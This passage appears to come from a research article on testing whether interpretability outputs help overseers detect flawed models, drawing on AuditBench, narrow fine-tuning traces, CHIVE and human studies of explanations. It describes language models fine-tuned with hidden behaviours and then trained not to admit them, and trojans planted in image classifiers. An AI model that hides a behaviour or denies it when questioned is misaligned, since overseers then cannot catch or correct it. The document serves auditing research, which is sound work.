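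These decoys have to be about as strong and as noticeable as the real flaws, or the flawed models will still be the strangest ones. Participants also need a clear definition of a flaw, since someone could reasonably count a chatbot's habit of recommending lasagne as one. All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, so measuring false alarms with them requires training sound models separately.

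### Planting behaviours with conversations or documents

Sheshadri and colleagues made the AuditBench models by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, that is, training it further on a smaller dataset. Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways.

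| | Example conversations | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data for each behaviour** | 3,000 conversations designed around the behaviour, including borderline cases where it shouldn't appear, plus 3,000 ordinary ones | 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4 |
| **Where the data came from** | A Claude model with instructions to behave this way | Language models that expanded an invented story and about ten key facts |
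| **What the model learns from** | Demonstrations of the behaviour | Descriptions of the behaviour |

To check that each model had acquired its behaviour, the researchers put it through 50 scenarios designed to elicit that behaviour, and another language model scored how strongly it appeared. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This standard is looser than the spurious score's cut-off of 0.85, because a model can meet it by being only somewhat worse than before.

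Many of the models also admitted to their behaviour when asked, so an overseer would hardly need an interpretability method to find it. The researchers therefore trained them not to admit it, using two methods. One used only conversations with the admissions removed, and the other also used the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging admissions gives the 56 models. Models that learned their behaviour from documents still admitted to it more often than those that learned it from conversations, perhaps because they had learned it as a description. Auditors also found their hidden behaviours more easily.

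### The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Both methods are forms of narrow fine-tuning, in which much or all of the new data is about one thing. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning can make a planted behaviour unusually easy to read from a model's internal activity.

They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on the first few words of 10,000 random web texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five positions, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations:

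δ = average over texts x of [h′(x) − h(x)]

Here h(x) is the original model's activation and h′(x) is the fine-tuned model's. The researchers could translate δ into words relevant to the fine-tuned model's special subject, though δ should contain little information about that subject if fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles it. Adding a multiple of δ to the model's activations as it wrote also made the subject appear in unrelated answers. With this addition, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a heading about a cake-baking method.

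They then gave this information to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. When it could ask each model five questions, the agent identified at least the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lay along δ with the original model's activity. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if δ were a bias towards the training subject. The third model's result was hard to interpret because replacing its activity in other directions also made its predictions worse.

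Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. This is a problem for tests of interpretability outputs, because a hit rate measured on the cake model would apply only to models made the same way. A written readout that mentions cakes on every page would help overseers catch the cake model, but the same method might reveal nothing about a flaw that a model picked up from a broad mixture of data.

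One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated text for every ten about the subject weakened the traces substantially, but mixing also made models learn the planted facts less well. One small Llama model lost almost all of the traces, but also some of the flaw that the test needed.

### The same habit, trained in different ways

Some of the models that were hard to read in that experiment may have had weaker flaws. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the reference version. They also checked how often the habits appeared where they shouldn't, which was in 0.14% of responses on average.

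*The Model Organism Lottery* describes 61 small models made with three harmless habits. The researchers instilled the habits using example conversations, synthetic documents and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In the most realistic version, they put the habit into the preference data from the model's original training, so there was no separate fine-tuning step. The altered examples made up less than 2.5% of that data, according to the researchers' online summary.

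Another 96 models learned their habits from other models' answers. The researchers then tested how often an AI investigator identified the right habit with help from activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations.

| How the researchers made the models | Average success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| **Trained directly on the habit, all methods** | 41.1% |
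| **Habit placed in the original preference data** | 10.8% |
| **Learned from the answers of another trained model** | 16.3% |
| **Learned from a model that had preference training** | 5.6% |

Although the odd habits were the same and about equally strong, a researcher who used only the first kind of model might conclude that activation oracles are fairly good at finding them, while one who used only the last kind would conclude that the oracles hardly work. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that models trained on another model's answers are harder to read because those answers are in an ordinary style, unlike artificial training texts.

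Their results also cast doubt on mixing as a general remedy. With equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, success with activation oracles fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. The order of the methods from easiest to hardest varied with the habit and the base model, so testing one method can't replace testing the others. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the one set of models where they tried it, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

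These models had about a billion parameters and trivial habits, so they were far from a large model that deceives its users. But the differences are big enough that a test of interpretability outputs should include flaws planted in several ways, with their strength matched and reported.

### Naturally occurring behaviours with verified causes

Varying how flaws are trained in doesn't fully answer the objection that planted flaws are unlike natural ones. Somebody has to think of a flaw before planting it, so it tends to be one that people can easily name. A planted behaviour also often looks out of place inside the model. For example, an auditor trying to find a secret word that a model has learned to hint at can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the conversation. When a model with no planted flaw makes an ordinary mistake, the cause is often one of many unremarkable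 things in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start from natural behaviours and establish their causes by experiment. Their automated system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to recognise the behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. An AI judge then checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

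In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that included a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite its name, "max" isn't the largest number the function can return. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this sort of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The misleading names caused the mistake, which appeared in 1 of 30 responses when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

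A language model selects up to four experiments from each investigation: at most two that point to the cause and at most two that rule out other explanations. Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard claims in between. With 30 responses per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two rates can be as high as 13 points, so without this gap, many claims would be mislabelled by chance. The spurious score also involves changing the input, measuring the output and discarding unclear cases.

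The false claims serve the same purpose as sound models with decoys, because each describes an edit that the investigator thought promising enough to try. A language model that doesn't know the result writes the description of each edit, so that the wording doesn't give the answer away. The researchers also remove claims with vague causes, claims that fail when another agent repeats the edit, and claims whose edits change several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims. The researchers don't treat the investigator's written explanations as correct answers, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

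Natural behaviours may well be harder for interpretability methods than planted ones. Three tools that had helped auditors with planted behaviours did not help in judging CHIVE's claims, though this may be partly because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden behaviour.

CHIVE has its own selection problem because it keeps behaviours that are frequent and have a clear cause in the prompt, which anyone who can run the model could discover by editing the prompt. Interpretability matters most where no such experiment is possible, for example when checking whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limitation, and argue that failure on the checkable cases is a bad sign for performance on the others.

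The verified answers also don't show whether a whole model is sound, because they only concern the causes of particular behaviours. CHIVE therefore suits experiments where people judge explanations of a model's answers, but experiments where they approve or reject whole models still need planted flaws.

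## Choosing what to compare the interpretability output with

To find out whether an interpretability output helps overseers tell flawed models from sound ones, researchers need a comparison group that works without it. They have to decide whether to show that group nothing in its place, the model's ordinary answers, an equal amount of simpler material, or a placebo.

The choice of comparison matters because people shown an extra display usually take longer over the task, have more information to work with and pay closer attention. They may also find a model more convincing simply because it comes with an explanation.

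| What the comparison group sees | What a gain over this group rules out | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the task** | Guessing, and clues in the task itself | The model's answers, extra material, time, attention or persuasion |
| **The model's answers as well** | The benefit of seeing the answers | Extra material, time, attention or persuasion |
| **The answers and as much simpler material** | The benefit of having more to look at, and most of the extra time | The persuasive look of a technical explanation |
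| **The answers and a placebo** | Extra time, attention and persuasion | Harm done by the placebo, if it misleads people |

### What the model's answers contribute

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews. Some workers had help from a classifier that was 87% accurate.

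Workers who saw only the reviews were right 51.1% of the time, about as good as guessing. Those who also saw the classifier's verdicts were right 61.9% of the time. Another group, who saw the verdicts and a heatmap of the ten words the classifier weighted most heavily in each review, were right 72.5% of the time. The verdict and heatmap together added 21 points over the reviews alone, but about half of that gain came from the verdict.

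Overseers can nearly always see a model's answers, so withholding them from the comparison group exaggerates what an interpretability output adds. The group also needs a fair chance to use the answers. Minder and colleagues helped with this by letting their chat-only agent ask ten times as many questions as the agent with information from the activations.

### A grid of 50 sorted pictures

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave their comparison group the model's answers and as many pictures as everyone else. The pictures, drawn by a program they wrote called Two4Two, showed two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs sits further in on a Peeky than on a Stretchy. Participants had never seen these animals, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge, as people can with wolves and huskies.

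The position of the legs is a number from 0 to 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so between 0.48 and 0.52 the legs don't show which animal it is. A classifier can therefore improve its accuracy by using other cues, and the researchers deliberately added two. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks is a weaker cue. Outside the ambiguous range, Peekies mostly have cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly have round ones, but within it shape has no connection with the animal. Background colour and body posture have no connection with the animal in any part of the range.

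The researchers trained a neural network on these pictures, then redrew pictures with one attribute changed to see what it relied on. Changing the legs flipped its prediction 41.7% of the time, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9%, posture (bending the body) 3.6% and background 2.6%. Changes in posture or background flipped the prediction nearly as often as changes in shape, but they pushed the network's score in no particular direction. They explained less than 1% of the variation in the score, while changes in shape explained 31%. The right answers are therefore clear for legs and colour, but a participant who called posture relevant and shape irrelevant would be only slightly wrong.

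A first study of 50 people tested only the comparison condition, to make sure it left room for improvement. It did, since only 49% of those whose answers the researchers kept noticed the colour bias. The main study had 240 participants in three equal groups:

- The baseline group saw a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
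- The counterfactual group saw pictures altered step by step to change the network's score. This network converts a picture into a list of numbers, z, and calculates its score as w·z + b, where w and b are fixed after training. It can also convert any such list back into a picture. The researchers added a multiple of w to z, which raises or lowers the score by a known amount, and converted the result back.
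- The concept group saw five patterns that an algorithm had found in the network's internal activity. Each appeared as rows of example pictures with the matching regions highlighted.

Everyone then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system. Calling background or posture relevant counts as a false alarm.

| Share who called the attribute relevant | Baseline grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
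|---|---|---|---|
| **Legs (relevant)** | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| **Colour (planted bias)** | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| **Shape (planted bias)** | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| **Background (irrelevant)** | 4.2% | 21.0% | 81.4% |
| **Posture (irrelevant)** | 29.6% | 29.0% | 67.8% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals beat concepts by 52 points but beat the grid by less than 4, and the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing only the two explanation methods would have made counterfactuals look like a great success.

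Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but they also led five times as many people as the grid did to suspect the background, which overall accuracy doesn't show. The average hit rate for the two planted biases was 76% with the grid and 86% with counterfactuals, while the average false-alarm rate for the two irrelevant attributes was 17% and 25%. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well people tell relevant attributes from irrelevant ones, and c measures how reluctant they are to call an attribute relevant. Here d′ is about 1.67 with the grid and 1.77 with counterfactuals, while c falls from +0.12 to −0.21. This calculation is rough because it pools different people and attributes, but it suggests that counterfactuals mainly made people readier to call attributes relevant.

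The false alarms arose because the altered pictures also changed slightly in background colour, by about a tenth as much as they changed in animal colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background mattered. In the baseline group, many people who missed the colour bias had expected that colour, if relevant, would fit every picture, so they dismissed it when they found a blue Stretchy.

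The concept group did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so their displays must have misled them. Many expected the system to highlight a relevant feature in isolation, but the highlighted regions often covered the whole animal. Highlighting a region also can't show whether the colour or the shape of the blocks in it matters.

The comparison may even overstate how well the two explanation methods work. The researchers excluded people whose written answers suggested that they had badly misunderstood the task or had copied and pasted their answers. This removed 9 of 80 people from the baseline group, but 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If the explanations confused some of those people, that confusion was part of what the study should have measured.

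### Photographs against synthetic visualizations

A natural comparison for a synthetic feature visualization is the set of photographs that most strongly activate the same component of the network. To make the synthetic image, researchers start with random noise and adjust the pixels step by step until the image strongly activates the component. Finding the photographs is simpler because it only requires searching a collection.

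*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic images with photographs as explanations of components in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Participants saw images that activated a component strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten people in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% without either. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. Without the comparison with photographs, synthetic images would have looked very useful. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, and experts did no better than lay people.

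The test images were also photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage, though Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network handles natural images. A more serious problem for flaw detection is that features occur together in photographs. If every X-ray of a young child has a hospital tag, the X-rays that most activate a component will show both small bones and a tag, and an overseer can't tell which of them matters, whereas a synthetic image might show the tag alone.

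*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether synthetic images have this advantage. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the component more. Five groups of 50 online workers saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch, or no reference images.

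Workers were right 66% or 67% of the time with each of the four kinds of reference image, so the synthetic ones had no clear advantage. Workers with no reference images were right 60% of the time, since the covered photograph itself gives clues. A simple rule, choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, would have scored 63%. Workers with the visualizations therefore scored 17 points above guessing, but only 7 points above workers with no images and 4 points above the rule. Workers also took longer when they had reference images, so closer inspection of the photograph could account for some of the 7 points.

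Both experiments used a single old network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task with nine image models and collected over 130,000 responses. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in every model where the two were compared, and newer models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, but the test images were the most extreme in the collection. When the researchers used slightly less extreme test images for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images.

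None of these participants was looking for flaws, and the results aren't direct evidence about language models. But some newer outputs use the simpler method, such as the rows of chest X-rays for each feature of the collapsed-lung classifier. A fair comparison for those rows would be X-rays sorted by the classifier's score, as in the grid of Peekies and Stretchies.

### Placebo explanations

Lai and Tan also gave some workers the classifier's verdict with a heatmap over randomly chosen words. Workers agreed with the classifier on 73.4% of reviews with the random heatmap and 78.7% with the real one, both well above the rate for the verdict alone. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) re-analysed the data and estimated that the real heatmap improved accuracy by 10 percentage points over the verdict alone, and the random one by 7. Most of the apparent benefit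 therefore did not depend on which words the heatmap marked.

A meaningless heatmap can raise accuracy by making people agree more often with a classifier that is usually right. If workers had agreed at random with 78.7% of the verdicts of a classifier that is right 87% of the time, they would have been right 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71% of the time. This is close to the 72.5% that workers achieved with the real heatmap, and those workers did not agree significantly more often with correct verdicts than with incorrect ones. A display that only increases agreement makes it harder for overseers to do their job of noticing incorrect verdicts.

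People may notice that random highlighting makes no sense, which weakens it as a placebo. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a more convincing placebo for a version of the wolf and husky task. One group learned from real explanations, one from pictures alone, and one from maps of what stands out in each picture, calculated without the classifier. These maps look reasonable and give people just as much to study, so they control for the possibility that explanations help only by making participants more engaged. Ribeiro and colleagues' original husky experiment had no such control.

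Researchers can replace a written explanation with one written for a different case. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use and two language models as the readers. Neither the real nor the swapped explanations improved the readers' accuracy, but both raised their confidence.

Another comparison kept the information the same and changed only its form. The written explanations restated attribution scores and error statistics in prose, so the comparison group received those numbers directly. Readers with only the numbers judged the size of the forecast's error correctly 41.7% of the time, compared with 39.2% for readers who also had the prose. If the comparison group had not received the numbers, any gain could have come from the information in the prose rather than its form.

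Placebo explanations are also useful for checking whether a study is using the right measure. In a chess-puzzle experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people found placebo explanations about as satisfying as actionable ones, but people given the actionable ones solved the puzzles better. Measuring only satisfaction would have missed this difference.

A placebo readout must be uninformative without being misleading. If the people overseeing flawed models received placebo readouts only from sound models, they would be more likely to reach the wrong verdict, and the real readouts would seem more useful than they are. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the placebo at random from all the other models in the test. They can also include a group that sees only the models' answers, which should do about as well as the placebo group if the placebo is harmless.

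### How much an ideal user could gain

When an explanation doesn't help, the explanation may lack useful information, people may fail to use it, or they may have known enough already. Guo and colleagues propose a benchmark to distinguish these cases. They imagine an ideal user who knows exactly how often each piece of evidence goes with each truth, and calculate that user's average payoff:

R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

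Here v is the evidence the user sees in a particular case, drawn from the possible evidence V. The truth is s (say, flawed or sound), the verdict is a, and u is the payoff for giving verdict a when the truth is s. For each v, the ideal user picks the verdict with the highest expected payoff. R(∅) is the expected payoff from the best single verdict with no evidence, so evidence can add at most R(V) − R(∅).

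Suppose half the models in a test are flawed and a correct verdict is worth 1 point. Giving the same verdict every time earns 0.50 on average. If an ideal user of all the material would earn 0.90, there are 0.40 points to gain. Researchers can run a pilot without explanations and calculate what an ideal user could earn from the participants' verdicts alone. If that score is 0.85, an explanation can add at most 0.05, so even an excellent one will appear to do little.

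In the hotel-review study, people's unaided verdicts captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, which left plenty of room for help. Guo and colleagues found little room for help in a study where people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations added almost nothing to what people could already tell and changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. A pilot would have shown this before the full study.

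The researchers also proved that an explanation calculated from the input and the model's answer can't help an ideal user who already has both, because such a user could work out everything it contains. Such an explanation can help real people only because they don't extract everything from what they see. However, the proof may not cover the inspection of whole models, because an output based on a model's internal activity can contain information that the input and the answer do not. For example, a bone-age model that relies on the hospital tag and one that relies on the bones can give the same answer to the same X-ray, but their internal activity will differ.

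Estimating the benchmark also takes some judgement. Each review appears only once in the data, so an ideal user could memorise the right answers. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews, but their estimate then depends on how they group them.

They also applied the method to sparse autoencoders. A language model, playing the overseer, had to decide whether a small language model had trained on toxic comments, given a prompt, the small model's continuation, and labels for its one to five most important features. The information available to an ideal user stopped growing after three features, but the simulated overseer's accuracy kept rising slowly, by 2 points with three features and 4 with five, so it was leaving most of the available information unused. The prompt with labels also described the overseer as a security analyst, while the prompt without labels did not. This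 probably doesn't explain the gain, since one label with the same description added nothing, but a placebo with labels for random features would have been a better comparison.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

If an explanation helps because of what it contains, making it less accurate should make it less helpful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 online participants. Each saw jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Every curve was a random walk with an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of its own, so people needed a heatmap to know which one determined the class.

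The researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place, and changed nothing else about its appearance. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy in predicting the AI |
|---|---|
| **100%** | 69.0% |
| **85%** | 62.5% |
| **70%** | 54.4% |
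| **55%** | 52.5% |

The drop in people's accuracy between the 100% and 70% heatmaps is too large to be chance. The results don't show whether the 85% heatmaps were worse than perfect ones. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because people were already close to guessing. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others stayed near 50%. With 70% heatmaps, nobody got more than 75% right.

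People were poor judges of how much they had understood. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had perfect heatmaps. Only 12 of the 23 successful predictors could describe the rule correctly.

Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the least accurate heatmaps were merely useless or drew people away from the right part of the curve. A group that saw only the curves would have shown which. The simulated AI also always used the right rule, so a correct explanation of the AI was also a correct explanation of the task. When a model is flawed, a correct explanation shows the wrong rule, and the overseer has to recognise that the rule is wrong. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would test whether people notice when the AI's rule is wrong.

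## What to ask the participants

Nearly half of the participants who successfully predicted the AI's behavior in Baer and colleagues' study couldn't describe the rule it followed. Whether these participants seem to understand the AI therefore depends on whether researchers ask them for predictions or for the rule. The choice of question matters just as much when participants are looking for flaws.

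| Question | What it measures | What researchers can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| **Is this model flawed?** | Detection at one threshold | d′ and c |
| **How likely is it that this model is flawed?** (graded rating) | Detection at several thresholds | The ROC curve and the area under it |
| **Would you release this model?** | Detection mixed with a judgement of how much the flaw matters | Rejection rates for flawed and sound models, but not a clean d′ |
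| **Which of these flaws does it have?** | Identification, given that there is a flaw | The share of correct choices, but no false-alarm rate and no c |
| **What is wrong with it?** (own words) | Identification without hints | The share of correct descriptions and the number of wrong ones |
| **Where is the flaw?** | Localisation | With a rating as well, an ROC curve that counts only correctly located hits |

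### Release ratings for dog-breed classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people whether they would release a model. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience of machine learning. They played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with a model's labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. They also gave a reason for their rating, either from a list of four or in their own words.

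The normal model had learned ten dog breeds from ordinary photographs. Another had learned from photographs in which each breed always had the same background, with every beagle in a canyon and every Great Pyrenees in snow. A third had trained on random labels. The researchers had reset the final layer of a fourth to random values. In the last condition, the normal model labelled breeds it had never seen in training.

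The heatmaps came from three methods. Gradient scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would alter the model's output. SmoothGrad averages these scores over many noisy copies of the picture, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the picture.

| Heatmap method | Normal model, median rating (mean) | Model relying on backgrounds, median rating (mean) |
|---|---|---|
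| **Gradient** | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| **SmoothGrad** | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

Participants were more decisive about the other three conditions. They gave the model with random labels a median rating of 1 or 2, whichever heatmaps they saw, and also rejected the model with the reset layer and the one given unfamiliar breeds. Their main reason was that the labels were wrong. Anyone who can recognise a pug can reject a model that calls it a beagle without using the heatmap, so these conditions hardly tested the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about.

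Most participants said the heatmap for the model that relied on backgrounds didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended selling the model. With Integrated Gradients, this model's average rating was slightly higher than the normal model's, largely because people were less willing to approve the normal one. People apparently couldn't tell the two models apart, but without the normal model for comparison, the flawed model's median rating of 3 would have looked like mild doubt about it.

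With the other two methods, the flawed model's average rating was 1.5 and 1.8 points lower than the normal model's, but this isn't firm evidence that the heatmaps helped. Nobody judged the models without heatmaps. The researchers had also replaced the backgrounds of pictures shown with the flawed model, so participants may have been reacting to odd-looking pictures. The statistical tests compared the heatmap methods for each model, but testing detection would require comparing the two models for each method.

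### Noticing a flaw and accepting it

A participant might give a low release rating because they noticed the flaw, or because they are cautious about selling any model. A high rating could come from someone who missed the flaw or from someone who saw it and didn't mind. In pilot studies for their experiment with abstract animals, Sixt and colleagues found that participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

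Release decisions depend on costs as well as evidence. Suppose a tester thinks there is a probability p that a model is flawed. Releasing a flawed model would lose L, and releasing a sound one would gain G. Releasing is worthwhile if

p · L < (1 − p) · G

or, equivalently, if p is below G / (G + L). If the loss and the gain are equal, the tester should release the model whenever p is below 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, p has to be below 10%. Two testers who both put the probability at 30% could therefore give opposite answers.

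Being equally cautious about every model would only move a tester's criterion, and d′ would still measure detection. Opinions about particular flaws are a bigger problem because they can change d′ itself. Suppose testers suspect a flaw in 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68. If they consider a quarter of the suspected flaws in each group harmless and approve those models anyway, they will reject only 60% of the flawed models and 15% of the sound ones. Their d′ falls to 1.29, although they notice flaws as well as before.

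The right answer can also depend on how customers will use the model. Adebayo and colleagues' participants approved the normal model when it labelled familiar breeds and rejected the same model when it labelled unfamiliar ones. We can't call either answer a mistake without knowing which dogs customers will photograph. Researchers can avoid this problem by first asking participants whether the model has a predefined defect, and then asking separately whether they would release it. The second question is still useful because overseers often have to decide whether to release a model.

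### Choosing the flaw from a list

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) had people choose a planted flaw from eight options. The researchers altered a small part of an image classifier's training data to plant 12 trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as redrawing a picture in the texture of elephant skin, which made it answer "ice cream". The last four were ordinary objects in a photograph, such as a fork, which could make it answer "cicada". The pasted pictures worked at least 92% of the time, but the objects worked only 31% to 43%.

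Nine methods then produced images meant to reveal each trigger. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose which of eight pictures or words the images resembled. Random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, participants chose correctly 49% of the time, and no method succeeded with the style triggers.

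If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, a score of 49% would mean that they recognised it in about 42% of cases, since 0.42 + 0.58/8 = 0.49. Signal detection theory offers another way to adjust for guessing. It assumes that each option seems to fit the images to some degree and that people choose the one that seems to fit best. With m options, the share of correct choices is then:

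P(correct) = average over x of Φ(x)^(m − 1)

Here x is how well the right option seems to fit, drawn from a bell curve centred at d′, and Φ(x) is the probability that a given wrong option, whose curve is centred at 0, seems to fit less well. A score of 49% with eight options gives a d′ of about 1.3. With two options, people with the same ability would score 82%, so raw scores from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

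This d′ measures how well people tell the right flaw from the wrong ones, not how well they tell flawed models from sound ones. Casper and colleagues used one classifier, which had all 12 trojans, and gave participants no "none of these" option. With a sound classifier, the nine methods would still produce images and participants would still have to choose a trigger. A forced choice prevents a person's readiness to flag from affecting the score, but for the same reason it can't measure false alarms.

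Casper and colleagues warn that a forced choice can make a failed method look successful. Images from one method, TABOR, were essentially noise, but for some style triggers the noise may have resembled the right option more than the wrong ones. The score also depends on how hard the wrong options are to rule out. The researchers made them moderately difficult by choosing options similar to the trigger in colour or meaning.

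A simple improvement is to ask participants for a separate yes or no on each option, as Sixt and colleagues did for each attribute. Even with a single model, researchers can then calculate a hit rate from the options that apply and a false-alarm rate from the options that don't.

Researchers can also ask participants multiple-choice questions about where a model fails. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, used such questions to test whether a chat assistant helps people work with a model's explanations. Their 42 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals using a model's predictions and plots of how factors such as temperature contributed to those predictions. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made errors such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Some participants could ask questions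 of an assistant built on a language model, while the others had a fixed set of questions and answers.

After 16 practice cases with feedback, everyone made further predictions without the assistant or the fixed answers. They then answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it failed. For each question about failures, participants chose one of six ranges of values. The correct answer was the range where the model differed most from a version trained on all the data.

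Participants predicted rentals more accurately than the model, with an average error of 99 against 121. However, they identified only 34% of the failures with the assistant and 31% with the fixed answers, compared with 17% expected from guessing. They may have predicted better by using common sense about cycling and the weather, so measuring only predictive accuracy would have overstated how well they knew the model's weaknesses.

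Kruschel and colleagues expect that a larger sample would still show little difference between the two kinds of help. But their sample was so small that the results are compatible with an advantage of about ten percentage points for the assistant. All the participants also had the plots and the feedback, so the study can't show what either contributed.

### Describing the flaw in one's own words

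A list of options gives participants hints about what to look for. Researchers can avoid this by asking an open question, but they then have to decide which answers are close enough to count as correct.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) challenged researchers to name four secret triggers in the classifier from the 2023 study, using any method. Five entries each contained one guess per trigger, and 15 of the 20 guesses were right. The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" for a spoon and "flowerpot" for a potted plant, but not "Christmas tree" for the potted plant. Another entry's guess for the potted plant was "boxing gloves". That trigger made the classifier answer "punching bag", so the guess apparently came from the ordinary association between boxing gloves and punching bags rather than from the trigger. If participants had chosen from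 a list without boxing gloves, this mistake would have been hidden.

The 75% success rate isn't comparable with the 49% in the earlier study, because the entrants were specialists who could investigate the classifier however they wished. But like the earlier participants, they knew that each trigger existed, so the exercise measured identification rather than detection.

### Crediting a hit only for the right reason

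If participants give both a verdict and a reason, researchers can limit hits to cases where someone flags a flawed model and names the real flaw. The published totals from Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment imply that at most 12 of the 27 students both distrusted the classifier and mentioned snow or the background before seeing the explanations, and that at least 22 did both afterwards. Hits therefore rose by at least ten under this rule, compared with seven if any distrust of the classifier counts.

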